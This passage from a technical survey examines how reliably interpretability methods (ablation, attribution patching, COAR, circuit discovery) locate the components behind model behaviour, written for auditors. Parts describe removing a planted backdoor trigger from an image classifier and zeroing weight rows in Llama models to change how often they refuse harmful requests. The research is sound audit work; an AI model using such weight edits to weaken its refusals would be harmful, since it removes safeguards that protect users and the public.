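| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that support the right name slightly increased the logit difference in its favour. An auditor who only looked at the output would conclude that these heads do nothing or do harm. In the largest model, removing such heads reduced the logit difference by about two thirds of their contribution.

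One reason is that the smaller models have more suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads removed about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion one. The backups also restored less on balance in the larger models, though they hadn't disappeared. In the 12-billion model, the attention heads' responses added up to only 0.07 logits, but holding the main backups fixed increased the loss by 0.30. Later components that depend on those backups probably account for part of the gap.

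The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models. But all of this evidence comes from one task with templated sentences, and the largest model tested is much smaller than those a frontier developer would ask an auditor to examine, so assuming that repair keeps shrinking would be risky. The finding still shows that an auditor can't measure repair in a small model and apply the result to a large one.

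### Removing several components together

In the worked example, removing A alone lowers the output by 2.50 and removing B alone lowers it by 1.51, for a sum of about 4.0. Removing both lowers it by the full 10, because neither is left to compensate for the other. B's effect depends on whether A is present, so removing B lowers the output by 1.51 with A in place and by 7.50 after A is removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this change to search for backups. The analyst first measures the effect of removing each candidate from the intact model, then removes a chosen primary set of components and measures each candidate's effect again. The candidates whose effects grow the most are the likely backups. Any score based on removing one component at a time from the intact model can miss them, because a completely dormant backup looks the same as a component that does nothing. The search needs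 only two runs for each candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 per prompt for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small.

In that model, removing the three name movers again had little effect, lowering the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The search ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Starting from other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the search's figure to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not just on disturbing the model.

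They also checked that the heads they found did the repairing. With the name movers removed, holding the search's top eight heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The method was less precise on other behaviours, where its scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests but had an average rank correlation of only 0.12.

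To test the lender's claim about the applicant's sex, an auditor can remove the feature that tracks sex. If the recommendations don't change, the auditor can keep it removed and test which other components now have a larger effect. If one of them also tracks sex, removing both might change the recommendations. This search only finds backups for the components the auditor starts with, so finding none doesn't rule out that sex affects the recommendations through a separate route that never involved that feature.

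### When the ablation removes more than the component

Self-repair usually makes a component look less important than it is. Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is, by removing something the component shares with the rest of the network. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, demonstrated this in convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring positions in a sequence. The networks had to label each position on a chromosome by which of two populations it came from. Tian wanted to know how much the networks gained from the blocks of layers that let them combine information over longer distances.

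One way to estimate how much these blocks contribute to accuracy is to remove them from the trained network. Another is to train a new network without them. On simulated chromosomes, removing the blocks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but the network trained without them was only 4.2 points less accurate than the full one, so the first estimate is 8.3 times the second. On real human genomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

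The discrepancy came from the normalisation, which in these networks computed its mean and scale over the whole sequence and so gave every position a summary of all the others. Where long stretches share one label, that summary alone is nearly enough to guess the label. Each block contained its own normalisation layers, so removing a block also removed part of this second route for information between positions, and the ablation attributed the effect of both removals to the block. The retrained network could still get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers.

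Tian confirmed the explanation by changing only the normalisation, at one level of difficulty:

| Normalisation | Summary of the whole sequence when in use? | Loss from removal (points) | Loss after retraining (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch (fixed values after training) | No | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
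| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

When Tian removed a smaller set of blocks, the network kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy on the easiest task but only 28% on the hardest. After retraining, it kept 97% on the easiest and 90% on the hardest. The ablation alone would also have led an analyst to conclude, wrongly, that harder tasks depend far more on these blocks.

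The problem arises only if a network computes its normalisation statistics along the current sequence at inference, and it matters most when labels rarely change. Of 13 published models whose code Tian checked, two met the condition on normalisation: ASFormer, which labels actions in video, and the front end of the speech tool pyannote.audio. Transformer language models normalise each token separately, so this confound doesn't affect them. Even when Tian trained a transformer with normalisation statistics pooled over the sequence, its accuracy changed by only about 0.2 points, because attention already gave it access to every position.

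Retraining shows whether a network could learn the task without a component, while ablation shows whether the trained network uses that component. Auditors usually need to know about the deployed model, and they can rarely retrain it.

A related problem could still arise in OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 because they have an extra normalisation step after each attention layer. If an auditor zeroes one large head, this step will enlarge the output of the layer's other heads, and the measured effect will include that change. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation scale held at its original value would show how much of the effect comes from the head itself.

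## How well do attribution scores predict the effects of ablation?

Ablating components one at a time takes one model run per component, which is impractical for a large model. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Scoring every component with little compute would let an auditor choose which few to ablate, but only if the scores predict the effects of ablation. In published tests, the agreement between scores and ablation effects ranges from nearly perfect to none.

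### Estimating a patch from the gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, then computes gradients with one backward pass on the original. For each component,

Estimated effect = (a − r) · g

Here a is the component's output on the original prompt, r is its output on the second prompt, and g is the gradient of the model's output with respect to a, computed on the original prompt. The estimate assumes that this gradient stays constant as the component's output changes from a to r. Scoring every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

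In the three-component example where B compensates for A, the gradient for A's first entry is 0.625.

| A's output (3, 0) replaced with | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| (0, 0) | 1.88 | 2.50 |

The estimate is 9% too low for the small change and 25% too low for the large one. *AtP* therefore recommends the method for small components such as heads and neurons, but expresses less confidence in it for whole layers.

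The study tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. It counted the runs needed to find the components with the largest effects, including those used to confirm each candidate by actually patching it. Attribution patching needed far fewer runs than the alternatives, such as patching components in groups. It did only somewhat worse when the second prompt was unrelated text. But the study compared rankings, so it doesn't show whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

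### Where the gradient misleads

If a component scores too high, the analyst finds out by patching it. An important component that scores too low is a bigger problem, because it never makes the shortlist for patching. *AtP* identifies two common causes of these low scores.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in gradient-based attribution scores. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and gives the first a weight of 0.998, because its attention score is 6 points higher. Small changes to the scores barely move that weight, so the gradient is close to zero. If a patch lowers the first position's score by 8 points, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a weight of about 0.98. One fix is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

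The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later components, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair creates this kind of cancellation, so components with active backups are especially easy to miss. To address this, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This method takes an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

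Attribution patching can also work in one model and fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the curvature of each network's response to predict large errors for the language model Pythia-410M on the name task but small ones for GPT-2. Good results in a published study are therefore weak evidence that the method will work in the model an auditor has to examine.

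The same paper proposes adding a curvature term to the estimate. In the worked example, such a term raises the estimate for zeroing A from 1.88 to 2.40, close to the true 2.50.

Another approach is to patch a few components and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on a single prompt have the same sign, so an analyst can estimate the shared error from a small sample and adjust the other scores. Across three behaviours, this reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates. Over many prompts from one task, attribution patching misestimated the same components in similar ways, so exact results on a few prompts also helped to correct the averages.

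### Fitting a model to many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, took their scores from ablations instead of gradients. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), zeroes a random few per cent of the components, records the output and repeats this many thousands of times with different random sets. It then fits a linear model:

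Predicted output = b + sum of wᵢ over the components left in place

The weight wᵢ is component i's attribution score, and b is a constant. The output is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The attribution scores were tested on new random sets by comparing predicted outputs with actual ones.

| Network and task | Components | Random ablations used | Correlation on new sets |
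|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.83–0.89 |

The components were filters in the two image networks and single rows of weight matrices in GPT-2. In GPT-2 the correlation was 0.89 when the new sets covered 1% of the components and 0.83 when they covered 5%.

COAR saves little or no computation over measuring single ablations directly. In ResNet-50, it used 100,000 runs per image, while ablating every filter once would take 22,720. Shah and colleagues report only slightly worse results with a half to a fifth as many runs, but that is still similar to the number needed for direct measurement. However, COAR also predicts the effect of removing many components together. Summing the exactly measured effects of single ablations predicted the effects of these joint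 ablations with a correlation of only 0.34.

A linear fit gives each component one weight, so it can't represent a component whose effect depends on which others are present. In the worked example, the output is 10 with A and B in place, 7.50 without A, 8.49 without B and 0 without either. The best linear fit to these four results gives A a weight of 5.50 and B a weight of 4.50. Its predictions correlate with the true outputs at 0.92, but A's weight is more than twice the 2.50 drop from removing A alone, because the weight averages A's effect with B present and its effect with B absent. An auditor who saw only the weights and the correlation wouldn't learn that B can largely compensate for the loss of A.

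The scores were still useful for finding components to remove. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier with a backdoor that made it label pictures containing a small blue square as aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used COAR scores from ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters to zero, about 1% of the total. Zeroing them raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point. This test required knowing the trigger in advance, and an auditor looking for a hidden backdoor usually would not know it.

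### Passing credit back through attention

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) describe UNPACK in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. The method needs only one forward pass and no gradients. It starts from direct logit attribution and passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that fed it, freezing the same quantities as DePass.

At each step, the method first divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, or an MLP's among its neurons, according to how much each contributed in the relevant direction. It then divides each share among the earlier components that produced it. For a head, a third of the credit goes to the components that supplied the content it moved. The other two thirds go to the components that determined where it attended, split equally between the attending position and the position it attended to. These shares can become very large when positive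 and negative terms nearly cancel, so the method limits how much any step can amplify the credit. Without that limit, the method's ranking of input tokens was close to chance.

Chen and colleagues compared attribution scores with the effects of ablation in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used scores from the first part of the calculation, before any credit passed backward. These scores measured how strongly a component influenced later attention scores or the inputs to later neurons. For the matching ablation, they removed the component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, but left its direct contribution to the model's output in place. They then measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

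Within a layer, the average rank correlation between attribution scores and ablation effects was 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs. The agreement held at every model size, but the test was fairly easy. The team ablated only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, so most had scores further apart than neighbours in a full ranking would. With five items, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.8. The team also measured the average effect over 200 sentences, not the effect on any one output.

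The full backward calculation did well on the name task in GPT-2 small when it left out the heads in layer 0, the first layer. Among the remaining heads that influenced where the name movers attended, it ranked an S-inhibition head first on a typical prompt, in agreement with Wang and colleagues' path patching. When the layer 0 heads were included, the highest-ranked S-inhibition head fell to third.

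To find out why layer 0 scored so highly, Chen and colleagues compared each prompt with a matched one that used three different names instead of repeating one. Credit to the known circuit fell sharply on the matched prompts. A duplicate token head in layer 3 supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads on the original prompts, but only 0.2% on the matched ones. The strongest layer-0 head supplied 13.9% on the original prompts and 14.4% on the matched ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer-0 heads behave like a constant, contributing to every prompt whether or not the model is doing the task.

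An auditor could use the same control on a refusal by recomputing the scores on a harmless request with nearly the same wording. Heads that keep their scores are probably not responding to the harmful content. But the control can also rule out real parts of a mechanism. Two of the layer-0 heads that kept much of their scores are duplicate token heads, which Wang and colleagues had included in the circuit. Some behaviours also have no suitable matched prompt, and Chen and colleagues couldn't construct one for the greater-than task.

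### When does summed attribution equal the effect?

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* states a condition under which attribution gives the size of an intervention's effect. The researchers gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A. They measured how much the logit difference between two answer words, "various" and "successful", changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and they call this change the count effect. Neither word was correct. The researchers wanted a response they could control precisely.

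Each head's score is calculated by projecting its output at the last token onto the direction separating the two words, then taking the difference between the two counts. The summed attribution, F, of a set of heads is the total of their scores. The scores omit the final normalisation and any effect a head has through later components.

By the theorem, if these omissions together change the effect of an intervention by at most ε, then zeroing the heads reduces the count effect by an amount within ε of F. The change from patching in the heads' average outputs from the other count is also within ε of F. For example, if F is 1.5 and ε is 0.2, each of these effects must lie between 1.3 and 1.7.

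The proof is little more than a subtraction, and the result depends on ε being small. The paper states that this is an additional condition and does not follow from components adding to the residual stream. Strong self-repair would make ε large. Analysts can't learn the size of ε from the scores alone, so they still need ablations. Weak effects are also harder to explain because the same ε is a larger share of them. An ε of 0.2 would be 84% of the smallest count effect in the study, but only 6% of the largest.

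Across 500 sets of heads for each of four symbol orders, summed attribution correlated with the effect of zeroing at 0.841–0.923 and with the effects of patching at 0.755–0.884. The researchers point out that a high correlation doesn't establish the bound. If every real effect were half the summed attribution, the correlation would be perfect, but the error would grow with the size of the score.

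They also searched for small sets of heads that account for the count effect. They used attribution to shortlist 192 of the model's 384 heads, then tested heads individually to cut the list to 48. From these, they built up sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that most improved the combined results of zeroing and patching. The table compares these sets with sets of the same size chosen by attribution alone, and with random heads from the same layers.

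| Order of symbols | Heads | Removed by searched set | Removed by top-scoring heads | Removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 70.4% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 93.4% | 6.1% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 89.5% | 6.9% |

Ablating the heads chosen by attribution alone removed slightly more of the effect than ablating those chosen by the compute-intensive search. The heads found by the search reproduced the effect better when patched, scoring 0.76–0.97 compared with 0.65–0.96. Attribution scores were therefore enough here for an auditor who only needs to find heads whose removal matters.

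The heads also affected accuracy outside the artificial task. In one test, the model read 16 short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and judged whether one state had more support than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only symbol sequences lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports. The symbol prompts used to select these heads and the reports both called for a yes or no, so the heads may weigh evidence or may just help write the answer.

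### Seven ways of ranking neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether seven ranking methods identify parts a model can do without. Each part was one row of a weight matrix, which produces one number inside the model. In separate tests, they zeroed the rows each method ranked lowest, which should do little damage, and the rows it ranked highest, which should do a lot.

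They also checked each ranking's stability by comparing a version based on 8 text samples with one based on 128. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with the lowest-ranked 30% of rows zeroed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weights times typical input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
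| Average activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps, and relevance propagation passes credit backward by fixed rules. The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at finding rows that could be removed with little damage, so getting the same ranking twice doesn't show an auditor that it is right. Removing rows at this level seriously damaged the model even with the best method. Average accuracy on eight standard tests fell to 39%, compared with about 28% when rows were chosen at random.

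In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows involved in refusal. They scored each row by how much it favoured complying over refusing, and picked rows that did so more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. Zeroing those rows should make the model refuse more. The choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered. When the team used relevance propagation to score the rows, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of hateful requests after the edit, compared with 27% after they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. For requests about crime, the figures were 93% and 26%.

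Edits based on average activation size reduced refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%, the opposite of the intended effect. Across the attribution methods, the successful edits also raised refusals on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 30% to 57–88%. For medical and legal requests, some edits zeroed about 10% of all rows, and the model lost its ability to solve maths problems.

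Editing the rows chosen by relevance propagation and editing those chosen by integrated gradients both increased refusals, although only 3–6% of the rows in the methods' combined top-1% lists appeared on both. Many different sets of rows can evidently produce the behaviour, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited rows are the mechanism behind it. Eswar and colleagues don't claim that the rows are necessary or unique. The experiment also found rows that suppress refusal, which aren't necessarily the rows that produce a refusal in the unedited model.

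The best method also varied by model. Integrated gradients did better than the other method in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but each method did better in half of the comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An auditor therefore has to check a ranking method on the model being audited.

### From many components to one

A high correlation between attribution scores and ablation effects is a good reason to use the scores to shortlist components, but it leaves wide uncertainty about any one component. If the correlation is r, the best linear prediction of an effect has a typical error of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the effects. At r = 0.9, that factor is 0.44. If the effects of a model's heads have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the typical error is 0.22 logits, so a head with a predicted effect of 0.1 could easily have a negative actual effect.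 The analyst also needs to ablate some components to fit the linear prediction, because the correlation would be the same if every score were doubled.

A few components with large effects can produce a high correlation even if the order of the others is mostly noise, as in Jantsch and colleagues' comparison on the name task. Published figures tend to average over prompts or groups of components. The 0.72 for attribution graphs comes from runs with attention frozen.

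Results for one output don't necessarily carry over to another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* kept the prompts and the selected heads the same but measured 256 different pairs of answer words for each symbol order. The heads met both of the study's targets in only 6% of cases. The targets were removing at least 85% of the count effect and scoring at least 0.70 on patching.

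If a developer says that particular heads caused a refusal and cites a correlation of 0.9 between attribution scores and ablation effects across the whole model, the auditor can test the claim by ablating those heads on the prompt that was refused. This takes one extra run and measures the heads' joint effect for the chosen replacement value. The scores are more useful for deciding which other components to test.

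A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the auditor can check a high score with a single ablation but can't check thousands of low ones. *AtP* describes a partial solution, which is to patch random groups of low-scoring components and compare the results with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the low-scoring components. The calculation assumes that effects within a group roughly add up, which may not hold if the group contains a component and its backup.

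## Would a second analyst reach the same attribution?

An auditor who repeats a developer's analysis may get a different answer even if neither makes a mistake. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

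Two analysts can disagree because they sampled different prompts, chose different but equally defensible settings, or picked different explanations that fit the model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the third cause as a deeper problem than ordinary estimation error. More prompts reduce disagreement from sampling, and a standard procedure removes disagreement from settings. A standard procedure would also make both analysts choose the same explanation when several fit equally well, but the choice would still be arbitrary.

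### Different prompts

Most of the evidence concerns automated circuit discovery. The usual method scores every connection between components, averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps the connections that pass a cut-off.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results vary by patching each connection of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the same effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

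Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a typical error of 5% of the mean. But small errors can still change the circuit, because a cut-off of 0.100 keeps a connection that scores 0.101 and drops one that scores 0.099. Many of a model's thousands of connections can score close to the cut-off.

To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of each dataset, across three tasks and three models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 in common. Overlap was higher for circuits from newly generated datasets (0.790) and from paraphrased prompts (0.799). Resampling may have lowered the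 overlap because each resample repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the originals. Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, so the problem may be worse in the models that auditors care about.

More data and better methods both help. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that overlap rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128. *Certified Circuits* (2026), also working with images, describes a method designed for stability that reached an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds.

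Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Some tools already include a smaller check, such as the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), which repeats circuit discovery on three resamples and reports the average overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends also reporting how much small changes to the settings affect the results.

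### Different settings

Small changes in method can change how faithful a circuit appears. Wang and colleagues found that their name-task circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated this score in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, in one version to a median well over 100%, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a much higher score than averaging the logit differences first.

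They also showed that the right circuit can depend on the replacement value. They used a tiny transformer with weights compiled from known instructions, so its algorithm wasn't in doubt. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zeros removes information the model needs. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

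Settings also affect which circuit an analyst finds. Méloux and colleagues compared two configurations of the same method on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. One found a circuit of 28 connections and the other a circuit of 10, and they shared only three connections. The circuits had error rates of 19% and 20%, so an auditor couldn't have used accuracy to choose between them.

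*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two ways of scoring components across six tasks and five models. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits one of the methods gave for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### What happens to a filed statement

A regulator may not care which connections are in a circuit as long as the conclusion stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether it does by taking circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small and turning them into short statements of the kind a developer might file under EU law.

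Mahale varied seven choices: the scoring method, the ablation method, the source of the replacement prompts, the metric for judging a circuit, the cut-off, the wording of the prompts and the random seed used to sample prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. A fixed program then described where in the model each circuit mostly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed).

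One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off rule. The other 7,561 each produced a statement. If two analysts had each picked one of these combinations at random, their statements would have differed 73.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 72.5–73.8%).

For the same behaviour, the most common statement was "early layers, distributed", which came from 41.1% of the combinations, followed by "late layers, sparse", which came from 28.5%.

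Requiring all analysts to use the same setting helped less than one might expect:

| What the two analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The seed made almost no difference, so nearly all the disagreement here came from settings rather than the sample of prompts. Circuit size made the biggest difference. In this experiment it resulted from the other choices, but a standard procedure could set it directly. That would improve agreement, but part of the improvement would mean little, because all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement. At each smaller size, the statements still differed in 34–58% of pairs.

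Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file:

π* ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is the share of defensible combinations that give the most common statement, and α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. In this experiment, π* was 3,107/7,561, or 0.411. The loosest tolerance that Mahale considered was α = 0.20, which requires a π* of at least 0.80, or 6,049 matching combinations. Even for the vaguest statement, which had only two possible versions, π* was 0.729, still below that threshold.

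Under this rule, a regulator doesn't need to decide which settings are correct. But the rule measures only agreement, and all the analysts could share the same error. A developer could also pass by listing very few settings or by wording the statement so broadly that almost any circuit would fit. Mahale's protocol offers some protection because the developer has to cite a source for each setting and publish the program that writes the statements.

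The 73.2% comes from one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but hadn't run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The discarded combinations also skew the result. One metric, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, lost only 13 of its 3,960 combinations, while another, which tests the circuit on its own, lost 3,083. The first metric therefore supplied 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%. The software also lacked some defensible options, such as Li and Janson's optimal constant.

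Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen connections. Circuit discovery therefore detects something real about the model, but in this case not enough to determine where the behaviour is located.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuits, either component A or component B is enough to activate a third. One analyst might report a circuit containing A and another a circuit containing B, and either circuit would reproduce the behaviour on its own. Using more prompts or better estimates would not show that either analyst is wrong.

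Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their introductory example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

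The researchers tried every part of the network that could work by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations, all consistent with the neurons' activity. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as the steps of each algorithm should. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

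When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but didn't guarantee a single explanation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can be faithful to the same task, even though nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some with few connections in common must produce nearly the same output. Unless the model is nearly undecided between answers, nearly identical outputs give the same answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that two competent analysts would find them. The resampling experiments don't show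 that analysts would find them either, because noisy estimates could also cause the instability in those experiments.

Better experiments can rule out some of the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several causes are each sufficient. In the example with A and B, disabling each one separately and then both together would show that either is enough. The two analysts could then agree on an explanation that includes both.

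### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Disagreement about circuits would matter less if the different circuits described the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they often do. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which a sequence of words recurs and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. Some prompts used common words and others used rare ones.

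In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, pairs of circuits from separate samples of equally common words had an average overlap of only 0.385. Yet circuits tested on each other's samples had 99.0–101.7% of their original accuracy. Some connections appeared only in circuits for words of a particular frequency. Adding these connections to a shared core improved accuracy on words of other frequencies by 81–97% as much as on words of that frequency.

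The team also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Using the same procedure, they then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

Mahale tested the argument on the circuits from *Explanation Multiplicity* by checking whether two circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits had similar success rates but succeeded on different prompts, which suggests they weren't interchangeable.

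These results conflict less than they seem to. In all but the smallest model, every circuit that Makou and colleagues compared kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's collection included 2,492 circuits with only 10 connections, and accuracy at the low end was 51%. Circuits that can't do the task are unlikely to be equivalent descriptions of how the model does it. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the most accurate circuits, so low accuracy doesn't explain the whole result.

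Makou and colleagues also report agreement on 78–93% of individual prompts, but this is weak evidence. Their circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, so two of them would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Swapping internal activations between prompts with common and rare words provides better evidence. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time.

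The studies also varied different things, with Makou and colleagues mainly changing the prompts and Mahale mainly changing the settings. When Makou and colleagues switched to a gradient-based discovery method but kept circuit size the same, the circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for their usual method. Circuits found with different prompts may well be interchangeable, but an auditor shouldn't assume that circuits found with different methods are.

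An auditor can also repeat the extraction and keep only the connections that recur. Of the connections that appeared for every word frequency, 57–82% turned up in all three repeated extractions, compared with 1–2% of those that appeared for only one frequency. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuit almost exactly.

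### Are claims about one component steadier?

A claim about one named component avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a cut-off or on choosing among thousands of connections. If two analysts ablate the component using the same model, prompt, output and replacement value, they should measure the same effect, apart from rounding. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Mahale's on such claims, so the evidence that they are more reproducible is indirect.

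In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports one attribution that held up very well across questions. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Among the neurons tested, the same one in layer 14 had the largest effect on each of the ten questions when Yavuz set it to zero. It also had the largest effect on ten new questions.

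The neuron's role is less clear. Zeroing it together with 11 other selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz used resampling, replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so they probably supply a constant signal that the model needs rather than information about a particular capital. Two analysts who zeroed the neurons would therefore agree that they matter, but an analyst who used resampling would conclude that they don't.

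An attribution can also be stable yet explain little about the behaviour in question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits are consistent (the same parts matter across prompts for one task) and specific (those parts matter more for that task than for others). It selected the top 10% of parts for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the parts selected on at least half of that task's prompts.

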